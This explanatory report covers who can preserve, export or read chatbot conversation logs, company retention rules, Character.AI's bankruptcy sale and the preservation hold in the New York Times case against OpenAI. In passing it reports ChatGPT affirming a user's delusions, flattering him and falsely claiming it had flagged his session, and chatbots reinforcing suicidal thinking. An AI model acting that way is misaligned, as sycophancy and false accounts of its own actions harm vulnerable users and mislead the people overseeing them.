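# Access to chatbot conversation logs for clinicians, families and researchers

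## What a chatbot log contains and why its legal status depends on who holds it

A conversation log is the stored record of a user's messages and a chatbot's replies, with times, uploaded files and other attached data. The company that runs the chatbot usually keeps it. Many logs include conversations about health. Stanford's policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* reports that 24 percent of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health purposes. It also cites an estimate by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that more than a million users show suicidal intent each week.

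Allan Brooks, then a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, created one such log in May 2025. He exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT over about three weeks and 300 hours, and came to believe he had discovered a new mathematics that could break the codes protecting banks and governments. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness. Brooks has since sued OpenAI. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) quotes him calling the log "a diary of my unravelling".

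Brooks used his chatbot log to complain to the company. Futurism reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read it with Brooks's permission, and the lawsuit may put it before a court. Clinicians and relatives can also have reason to want a log. Joe Alary, another Ontario man whose story Milton tells, ended up in a psychiatric ward after a similar spiral and refused mood stabilizers after his chatbot validated his doubts about them. A psychiatrist treating him would have wanted to read that exchange. If Brooks had been fifteen, his parents might have asked for his log, and if he had died, his executor might have. What each of these people can get depends on which part of the record they want, what they want to do with it, and who holds it.

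### What the company holds

For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and the company's other published documents describe the following material. Other companies may hold more or less.

| Material | What it includes | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Both sides of the conversation | All of it, in the chat history or an export, until deletion |
| Files | Uploaded documents, images, audio and video, and data from connected services | Uploads, in the chat or the account's file library |
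| Memory file | Saved details about the user and a running summary | Part of it |
| Metadata | Times, IP address, device, approximate location, features used | Message times and model names, in an export |
| Safety flags and summaries | Automated risk signals and short notes on earlier warning signs | OpenAI describes no screen that shows them |
| Reviewers' assessments | Staff judgments on whether a flagged chat breaks the rules, needs escalation or poses little risk | OpenAI describes no screen that shows them |

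Users may easily misjudge the memory file, the notes or summaries that a chatbot writes from past conversations and reuses in later ones. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the notes made from it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary on the settings page is only a "high-level view" and may leave out details that the system still uses.

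*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained from OpenAI and donated. The researchers searched it for traces of the internal tool that writes memories and found 2,050 entries. In 96 percent of cases, the user's message contained no explicit request to remember anything. The search for requests relied on trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so it will have missed some, though hardly enough to change this result. About 35 percent of participants had health information in memory, even though OpenAI says ChatGPT does not store sensitive details unless the user asks. These figures are approximate, because a language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time on a test sample. The researchers also judged that 84 percent of entries rested directly on what the user had written. Clinicians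 should not take the rest, about one in six, as the patient's own account without checking the messages.

Safety records are harder to obtain than the messages themselves. Automated systems scan conversations, and trained staff read the flagged ones in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company has since added "safety summaries", which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes on earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Turning off Memory does not stop OpenAI from using a user's earlier conversations for safety in this way. In OpenAI's own tests the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. These notes could matter as much as the messages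 to a bereaved family or a court, because they could help show what the company had detected and when.

A reader can't tell from the messages alone whether OpenAI noticed a problem. When Brooks realized what had happened and demanded that ChatGPT report itself, the chatbot replied that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability, but a relative who read only the log would conclude that OpenAI's staff were handling the case. Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, they showed ChatGPT agreeing unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattering him as unique in 91 percent. The tools could have flagged the conversation, but the text of the log doesn't show whether anything did at the time.

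Other people read logs for reasons unrelated to any one user's safety. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that outside workers review anonymized conversations to evaluate OpenAI's models, and that the company acknowledges some sensitive information may remain visible.

### Preservation, export, inspection and alert

A request for "access" to a log can mean any of four things. Preservation keeps the log from being deleted but does not yet let anyone read it. Export gives a copy to the user or someone acting for the user. Inspection lets someone other than the user read the log. An alert briefly warns another person that a system or reviewer has detected a risk, without including the log.

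A person may have a claim to some information about a conversation but not the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult can nominate a friend or relative whom the company may notify if reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm. The notice gives the general reason and no chat details. Parents with a linked teen account may also get a warning but cannot read the conversations. Project Lily's contractors read the text but are not supposed to learn whose it is. Brooks's lawsuit asks, among other things, that ChatGPT automatically report suicidal ideation or delusional beliefs to a user's emergency contacts. These reports would not entitle the contacts to read the conversations.

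Separating a claim to read a log from a claim to preserve it is useful in an emergency. A father whose adult son has just been hospitalized may have a weak claim to read the son's chats but a much stronger one to ask that nobody destroy them that month, since OpenAI generally removes deleted chats within 30 days.

*AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), a paper for the American Medical Informatics Association's policy summit, describes an invented patient, Nico, who has a history of anxiety and substance misuse and leaves hospital after a month of detox and therapy. No continuous outpatient support is available, so his care team recommends a chatbot, without telling him that it is not a licensed clinician and cannot manage a crisis. Over several weeks, Nico confides distressing thoughts to the chatbot that he no longer shares with his therapist or family. Its monitoring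 misses his growing suicidal thinking and alerts no one. When his family raises concerns, the care team cannot see what the chatbot has recorded or how it has replied. The paper does not mention that Nico could perhaps have exported the log himself, if the platform allowed it and he was well enough and willing, but the team had arranged no access that didn't depend on him.

### One text, several legal regimes

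Whether Nico's log counts as a medical record in the United States depends on who holds it and on whose behalf. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds health providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their data, and the contractors that handle patient information for them ("business associates"). Experts told CyberScoop that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly not count as covered entities under HIPAA's security rule. For apps, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) looks at whether the provider supplied the app, directly or through a contractor, to handle patient data on the provider's behalf. If the hospital only mentioned a consumer chatbot to Nico, HIPAA probably doesn't cover the company. If the hospital contracted for the service, HIPAA covers the log, and the contract could have let the care team see it.

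HIPAA can therefore cover one copy of a sentence and not another. Suppose a patient types into the ordinary version of ChatGPT that she has stopped taking her antipsychotic. HIPAA doesn't cover OpenAI's copy. She shows the chat to her psychiatrist, who copies the sentence into her chart. HIPAA covers the hospital's copy, but still not OpenAI's. A doctor at the hospital then pastes the note into a ChatGPT workspace that the hospital has under a HIPAA contract, so OpenAI now holds a second copy as the hospital's contractor. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) allows patient information in certain business products under such a contract, but not in the Free, Plus and Pro versions that consumers use.

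Medical records also move from hospitals to AI apps. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity each launched a health-specific AI product between January and March 2026. According to HHS, when a patient tells a hospital to send records to an app that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, the information loses HIPAA's protection on arrival, and the hospital generally may not refuse because it dislikes the app's privacy practices. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Healthcare Brew that many users may not know that HIPAA doesn't cover chatbots outside the healthcare system.

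The European Union's general data protection law, GDPR, and the United Kingdom's version of it instead put data concerning health in a special category that needs extra justification, whether the holder is OpenAI, a hospital or a university. The justification depends on the holder, and might be explicit consent for a company or the provision of care for a clinic. GDPR does not cover purely personal or household use, the handling of criminal matters by police and other competent authorities, or activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security. Users also have a right to a copy of their personal data, subject to exceptions. A safety note about an identifiable person's suicide risk looks like personal data, so European users can at least argue that they are entitled to see such notes, which the ChatGPT settings do not display.

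Even this category does not cover everything a psychiatrist would care about. Dash and colleagues found special-category data in 7 percent of memory entries but psychological information in 52 percent. One of their examples records that a user fears failure, especially over career decisions. This may reveal as much as a diagnosis, but it is probably not health data in law.

In the United States, consumer law fills part of the gap that HIPAA leaves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive users about privacy, so Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, somewhat overstated the point when she told The Record that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises". The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) also requires vendors of personal health records that HIPAA does not cover to notify the people affected,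 the agency and in some cases the media after a breach of unsecured, identifiable health data. The rule defines a personal health record as an electronic record of identifiable health information that serves mainly the individual and has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources, only one of which need supply health information. A chatbot connected to medical records fits this definition much better than a chat about feeling low. Tatum (2026), in *Ring the Alarm*, welcomes the rule's newer definitions but criticizes the FTC for enforcing it inconsistently. The rule gives a patient or relative notice of a breach but no right to read the log.

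Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires a company to obtain consent before it collects or shares consumer health data beyond what it needs to provide the service the person asked for. It also gives people the right to see and delete that data. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) acknowledges that some information may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada. The notice covers only the feature that connects health accounts to ChatGPT, so it does not settle whether the Washington law applies equally to symptoms typed into an ordinary chat.

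The federal Stored Communications Act limits when online providers may disclose the content of stored communications to outsiders, with exceptions such as the user's consent. How it applies to chatbot conversations matters most to relatives after a user's death.

### Why access is contested

Logs can show how a crisis developed when nobody around the person could see it. Brooks's older brother thought he was manic and told him to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT about this and said he was now playing down his ideas in front of his brother. ChatGPT's reply included a section on why he was not experiencing delusions of grandeur. A doctor who had spoken only to the family would not have known about the concealment or the encouragement behind it.

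People confide in chatbots partly because they expect that nobody they know will read what they write. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles on chatbots as therapists and found that privacy was the most discussed theme, appearing in 62 of them. Some of the articles suggest that anonymity lets users avoid stigma and so open up more than they would to a human therapist. One small study found this effect in participants who believed they were talking to a computer. The evidence is thin, since only 11 of the 101 articles used empirical methods such as surveys, but the mechanism is plausible. If it holds, the harm from opening logs to families and clinicians would fall largely on people who are never in a crisis that anyone investigates, because they would stop confiding.

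Reviewers and contractors already read chats, but a stranger reading an anonymized excerpt does not expose a person the way a mother or spouse reading the whole log does. Brooks has waived this privacy for himself, telling Milton that "the whole world should read my entire chat". If his brother had been able to read along in May 2025, he would probably have raised the alarm sooner, but Brooks might never have told ChatGPT what he was hiding from his brother.

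## How long companies keep logs and what deletes them

A company can only share a log that still exists when someone asks for it. Whether it does depends on the company's retention period (how long it keeps a log before deleting it) and on what the user has done in the meantime.

OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then removes its own copies within 30 days. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, and OpenAI deletes its copies within 30 days of the chat unless the user saves it, which turns it into an ordinary conversation. OpenAI may keep any of these copies longer for security or legal reasons.

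Other companies use different periods.

| Company and date of rules | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes | Temporary chats | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT (June 2026) | Until the user deletes them | Removed within 30 days | Removed within 30 days | Banned accounts and content, and anything the law requires; no period stated |
| Anthropic, Claude (late 2025) | Until the user deletes them | Removed within 30 days | About 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training; two years for chats flagged as breaking the rules, seven for their risk scores |
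| Google, Gemini (late 2025) | 18 months, unless the user picks another period | Removed, except copies already chosen for human review | Up to 72 hours | Up to three years for human-reviewed chats |

In 2025, Microsoft kept consumer Copilot chats for 18 months by default, while Meta's privacy policy set no fixed period for chats with its assistant. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters for weeks or months, stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Companies often revise these rules, so anyone with an active case should check the current version.

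If a user never changes the settings or deletes anything, Gemini removes older chats month by month, while ChatGPT can keep years of them. Gemini's default is better for privacy, but a family that learns about the chatbot late is better served by ChatGPT's longer history.

### What survives a deletion

After the man deletes his March 1 conversation, a saved memory that he has felt hopeless since his divorce could remain until he deletes that too. A temporary chat doesn't create memories, although a personalized temporary chat can use existing ones. For a clinician or relative, a leftover memory would be a poor substitute for the log, because it is in the chatbot's words and leaves out its replies to him.

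Deletion also doesn't remove text that OpenAI has already de-identified (stripped of details that point to the user) and separated from the account. OpenAI may do this with chats from users who let it train models on them. These copies are nearly useless as evidence because nobody can look them up by name. Some privacy risk remains, since a person who has mentioned his town, his employer and a rare illness may still be recognizable.

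If a user closes their ChatGPT account, OpenAI deletes their data within 30 days, with the same exceptions as for a single chat. If OpenAI bans the account for breaking its rules, it may keep the data to protect its services from further abuse, and it gives no end date. A banned user's log can therefore outlast that of a user who left voluntarily, though the banned user may no longer be able to log in and copy it. The longer retention probably helps few bereaved families, because confiding suicidal thoughts does not normally break a chatbot's rules.

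OpenAI also keeps an audit record of erasure requests so that it can verify that it complied. After the text is gone, this record might still show a family or a court that a person asked for deletion, and when. It is less clear whether OpenAI makes the same record when a user deletes a single chat. OpenAI says it logs all staff access to user content, which could help to establish whether anyone at the company ever read the messages.

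### Business, API and zero-retention accounts

People who sign up for ChatGPT themselves accept OpenAI's consumer terms. When a university or clinic buys ChatGPT for its members, OpenAI handles the content on that customer's behalf, under their contract. Organizations want control over that content because they have duties of their own, such as those to patients under HIPAA, and because they don't want their trade secrets in someone else's model. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces.

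Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may also be able to read what its members write. A student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account could therefore have less privacy from the university than she thinks, and her parents might do better to ask the university about the log than to ask OpenAI.

Developers use another kind of account, the API, to build a company's models into their own products. If a mental health app runs on OpenAI's models, for example, it sends each of the user's messages to OpenAI, which returns a reply. The app's developer usually stores the whole conversation so that the user can come back to it. OpenAI keeps its copy mainly to detect abuse, and in 2025 it normally deleted that copy after 30 days. Under a zero-retention agreement, the model provider does not store the messages after returning the reply.

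"Zero retention" applies only to the provider's copy of a log. The app's developer may keep its own copy for years, so relatives who write only to OpenAI might wrongly conclude that no log exists. They should first find out which company ran the app.

### How deletion defeats a later inquiry

People in crisis have ordinary reasons to delete chats. The man in the example may have been ashamed, or afraid that his wife would look at his phone. Someone becoming psychotic may distrust the company that holds the log.

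Suppose he dies on March 20, ten days after deleting the conversation. His wife, busy with a funeral and two children, hears about the chatbot from one of his friends in May, after OpenAI has finished deleting the conversation. If she had written to the company in the first week of April, a copy might still have existed, and she could have asked for it to be preserved. A coroner who investigates that summer may find a subscription on a bank statement and perhaps a saved memory, but no record of ChatGPT's replies.

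Families may not sue until long after a 30-day deletion period has ended. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI about eight months later. She alleged that one of its chatbots had exploited him sexually and strengthened his thoughts of suicide (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). A claim like that depends heavily on what the chatbot wrote. If Setzer had deleted his chats and the company had cleared them within 30 days, his mother would have had to rely on whatever remained on his devices.

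Automatic deletion can cause the same loss even if the user deletes nothing. Many US states give families two years to bring a claim for wrongful death, but Gemini's default retention period in 2025 was 18 months. A family could sue in time and find that the most important messages had already been deleted. Relatives can also destroy the evidence themselves, for instance by closing a dead person's accounts to stop the charges.

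Clinicians can run into this problem within weeks. If a patient deletes her chats the day before a six-week hospital stay, the company may have removed them by the time she is well enough to talk about them and want them back.

A court can order a company to stop deleting logs, as one did for ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI, but someone has to know to request the order.

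### The case for short retention

Companies still have reasons to delete logs. GDPR requires data minimization, which means that an organization may collect and hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. It also limits how long the organization may keep data in identifiable form. Once a company has deleted a log, it can't leak it, sell it or hand it to the police. Contractors can't read the log, and a new owner of the company can't find another use for it.

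Long retention puts every user's privacy at risk, though hardly any users will ever be the subject of an inquest or a lawsuit. A user may also have good reasons for deleting a chat that a later reader would not guess. For example, someone living with a violent partner may need the log to be gone.

However, the few people who need the records may need them very badly, and nobody can identify them all in advance. One compromise is to keep default retention periods short but let a relative or clinician quickly have logs preserved. This seems better than keeping everyone's logs for a long time, but it doesn't help a widow who first hears about the chatbot after the logs have been deleted.

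Companies could instead keep logs for longer when their own systems flag a risk. Anthropic's two-year period for flagged chats works roughly this way, although its purpose is to enforce the company's rules. The drawback is that the most painful conversations would be kept longest, already sorted by how troubled the user seemed. Character.AI showed in late 2026 what can happen to such an archive when the company runs out of money.

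### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts under court supervision, and the company may sell assets to pay them. Character.AI said in its court notice, reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), that it wanted to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets. Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The remaining assets were the app, the brand, the models and the users' logs.

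#### What the archive contained

The fullest official account of the archive is the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The archive covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors. It included sexual conversations between AI characters and children, and conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters that posed as therapists or physicians. Character.AI had linked each chat to the user's profile, to metadata such as the IP address and, for users it had flagged, to the risk scores it gave them.

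The figure of 21 million comes from the company's own records, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) cites by way of a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general. It counts accounts, so the number of people is probably somewhat lower. The count of minors may be too low because it depends on the ages users gave.

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It still held the old conversations a year later. If it had deleted them when it closed the feature, there would have been far fewer children's chats to bid on, but any family that had not yet come forward would have lost its evidence.

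#### The objections

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions in October for anyone who acquired Character.AI and its data. The company's lawyers included none of them in the 48-page contract they drafted for bidders, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Character.AI then chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities.

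In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of that bid. They made these points:

- The buyer would be free to ignore both the company's existing privacy policies and any deletion requests from users.
- Nothing would stop the buyer from passing the data on to another owner without telling users, the states or the court.
- Character.AI had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".
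- Under federal law, a company needs a parent's verified consent before it passes on the personal details of a child younger than 13.
- Character.AI had told bidders about its safety failures and legal exposure but had not told the court, the states or users.

They asked the court to reject the bidder and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. They also wanted the sale to exclude models that Character.AI had trained on such data, which matters because deleting a conversation does not necessarily remove it from a model. Jones points out that the FTC has ordered this remedy before. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy children's data and any models built from it.

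*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI said its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. This argument has some basis, because such policies commonly cover business sales. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy. Character.AI's stronger argument is the practical one that a transfer lets users keep their logs, without which the service would be of little use to them.

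A sale can leave the new owner bound by the old privacy promises, and a judge can attach privacy conditions to it. The opening bid for Character.ai would have released the buyer. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order moving the chats without users' further consent, and that the privacy promises would have ended when the sale closed. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", which goes too far as a general rule but describes the opening bid fairly well.

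The court process produced some protection. On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon declined to require a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on which data a bankrupt company may sell and on what terms, but he encouraged the company to consider one. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed Lucy Thomson to the role on November 18. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Shannon later approved Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder on condition that Character.AI name its backer, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

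#### The winning bid

Smirks and Pangs also won the auction. Character.AI put the bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million. Immersive Holdings is the backup buyer. Disney won its license for $20 million.

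Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner, but under-18s' accounts and associated data will not. This gives the attorneys general much of what they wanted for children, though the sale still includes the models and adults' conversations with "therapist" characters. The company describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards. Users could rely on that commitment much more safely if the judge wrote it into the order approving the sale.

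The wording on minors also leaves some cases unclear. A girl who used the service at fifteen in 2023 is now eighteen, so her account may no longer count as an under-18 account, even though she wrote every message in it as a child. A twelve-year-old who claimed to be twenty may not be identified as a minor.

As of December 5, 2026, the court has not approved the sale. The hearing is due on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the sale around the end of the month.

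#### What families stand to lose

Leaving children's logs out of the sale protects the children's privacy from the buyer, but the logs may not survive as evidence. Character.AI did not say in its announcement whether it will delete the logs, keep them or give them to someone else. After the sale, the bankrupt company will have no chat service to run and little reason to pay for storage. A parent who suspects that a chatbot contributed to a child's death or self-harm should therefore write to the company's bankruptcy lawyers and the privacy ombudsman before the sale closes to ask that the logs be preserved.

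Relatives of an adult user will probably have to deal with Smirks and Pangs, which would hold the log after the sale closes. Suing it over what happened before the sale would be harder. Character.AI has asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means that people with claims against Character.AI must seek payment from the money left in the bankruptcy. The bankruptcy filing also pauses most lawsuits against the company, and if an inquiry waits for the pause to end, the records could be moved or lost by then.

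A settlement may leave unresolved what happens to a child's log. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October after the parties settled, but Jones notes that it is still an open question whether the company has Setzer's chats in its data and whether it trained its models on them.

The attorneys general and the families want different things from the same archive. Destroying the data and the models, the remedy used against WW and Kurbo, would end the risk of resale, but it would also destroy the records of any child whose parents have not yet learned that a log exists. The court could instead order the company to seal the children's logs with an independent custodian for a fixed time, notify parents where it has contact details, and delete whatever nobody claims. That would leave less money for creditors, and parents would still have to show that they were entitled to read a log.

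## How courts and regulators stop deletion

A court or regulator can quickly order a company to preserve logs and settle later who may read them, because preservation alone gives nobody access. The company can delete the logs if nobody turns out to need them, but no ruling can restore deleted logs.

In the United States the duty to preserve logs usually comes from a lawsuit or the prospect of one, while in the United Kingdom a regulator can also impose it after a child's death. In the largest American example, newspapers wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence of copying. The case did not concern anyone's wellbeing, but it shows how a hold on chatbot logs works and how it affects other users.

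### The hold in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement on December 27, 2023, and other news publishers followed. Under US law, a company that faces a lawsuit, or should expect one, has to suspend its routine deletion of relevant records, which is called a litigation hold. The Times wrote to OpenAI on January 23, 2024 to remind it of this duty and listed users' requests and ChatGPT's output among the records to keep, according to the publishers' motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI continued to delete chats under its ordinary rules.

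A year later the publishers asked the court to step in. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked OpenAI why it couldn't set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that give people a right to deletion. By May 2025 it still hadn't said whether it would set those chats aside without an order, and the publishers had given the court figures suggesting that it was deleting many chats. Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

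OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Three days later, in a second *Order* (2025), Wang answered with an example she had first raised in January, of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. If such people delete their chats more often than other users do, the surviving chats will understate the copying. She left open whether keeping everything was proportionate, and invited the parties to find a way to test whether the deleted chats differed from the rest.

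District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld the hold on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Neither judge had data on this. To test it, the court later ordered OpenAI, in the linked case *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, to draw random samples from the held chats of US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The results are redacted in the public copy of the publishers' sanctions motion, so outsiders can't tell whether the judges were right. Their reasoning also applies to chats about suicide and psychosis. People who delete chats out of shame or fear are unlikely to be a random selection of users, and the chats they delete may be the ones a clinician would most want to see.

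The samples covered April 14 to May 14, 2025, although Wang signed the hold only on May 13. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company keeps chats marked for deletion for 30 days so that it can go back to them, which is probably why the samples start before the hold. A hold can therefore preserve roughly the last month of deleted chats as well as later ones.

### Privacy objections and the end of the hold

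The hold reached people with no connection to the lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API traffic, but not Enterprise and Edu accounts or developers with zero-retention agreements. For example, OpenAI kept a chat that a student deleted from a personal account in June 2025, but the hold did not affect a classmate using the university's Edu account.

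OpenAI (2025) told the court that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified its breadth. According to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), Wang replied at a May 27 hearing that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

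The objection is strong in that the hold overrode users' choice to have their chats deleted. It is weaker as a complaint about other people reading those chats, because the hold did not give the publishers access to them.

The two sides eventually negotiated a way out, which Wang approved on October 9, 2025. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, summarize its terms:

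- OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended as of September 26, 2025.
- The chats it had already set aside stay in place.
- Conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom drop out.
- OpenAI goes on preserving chats from certain accounts, which an appendix identifies by domain.

Later that month OpenAI said it would store "limited historical April–September 2025 user data" and would not hand it over to the Times, the court or anyone else for the time being. The lawsuit is still running, so those chats probably still exist. This could matter to an American family, though a British family would probably find nothing in the store. If a man in Ohio deleted his conversations in July 2025 and died that August, OpenAI may still hold them, although its usual 30-day deletion period ended long ago. His family's lawyer should ask about this stored data specifically,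 and the company will probably demand a court order before opening it.

### Which chats the publishers could read

Orders to hand over chats came later and concerned mostly different material.

| Chats | Period | What the court required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted and temporary chats under the hold | April to September 2025 | Keep them | OpenAI still held them in October 2025 |
| Random sample of consumer chats, de-identified | December 2022 to November 2024 | Hand over 20 million | Produced in December 2025, and with fewer redactions in January 2026 |
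| Two sets that OpenAI had already de-identified for its own tests | Before OpenAI installed a filter against copying | Hand over 88 million | Ordered in March 2026 |

The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million chats but accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and, according to its *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), offered to search it and pass on only the chats that might contain Times text. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million. Stein affirmed her ruling on January 5, 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

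According to the law firm Jones Walker, the court reasoned that even a chat with no copied article bears on OpenAI's fair use defense, because it can help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the newspapers. The court accepted that users have "sincere" privacy interests, but found them adequately protected, partly because the sample was much smaller than the full store of chats and partly because OpenAI had removed identifying details. A protective order also limited what the publishers could do with the material.

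Stein also distinguished the wiretap case OpenAI had relied on, in a passage the News Plaintiffs quote. He thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to a company that keeps them in the normal course of business. That description applies equally to a conversation about suicide and a request for a news summary, so a US court may not treat a chatbot like a therapist.

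Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes OpenAI's best reply, that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The same article suggests that OpenAI might have avoided the problem by collecting less data and keeping it for less time. Both points seem right. A court can only order a company to produce what it has, which adds to the case for short retention.

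In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) noted that, besides the newspapers, Wang had ordered it to give the same 20 million chats to a second group of plaintiffs, who are suing as a class. OpenAI's first de-identified version contained more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand for each chat, and Wang called it "unusable". A later section describes how de-identification can fail.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang then ordered OpenAI to produce the 88 million chats on March 9, 2026, with fuller reasons to follow. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the chats as "recently discovered" and say that the parties were to settle the privacy terms in a confidential conference. The publishers say OpenAI told them in May that the larger of the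 two sets, 78 million chats, had been open to their inspection since April 2025.

#### Whether OpenAI obeyed the hold

In a July 2026 motion, the publishers accused OpenAI of destroying billions of chats after the lawsuit began and of continuing to delete after May 13, 2025. They say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the 20 million chats in the sample, half of those because it had deleted the originals, and they want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. These are one side's allegations, though Wang said in February 2026 that there was still an issue over how and whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI responded that the publishers had mischaracterized events and built their request on routine practices in heavily litigated cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

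OpenAI has since used the sample in its own defense. In a brief of October 23, 2026, it said its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats, according to the summary in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the figure is right, lawyers gained access to a huge number of private conversations to find a few copied passages. The publishers would say that the missing chats distort the count and that the sample could show more than copying. At the start of November they were still waiting for a ruling on their main claims, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

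### After a child's death in the United Kingdom

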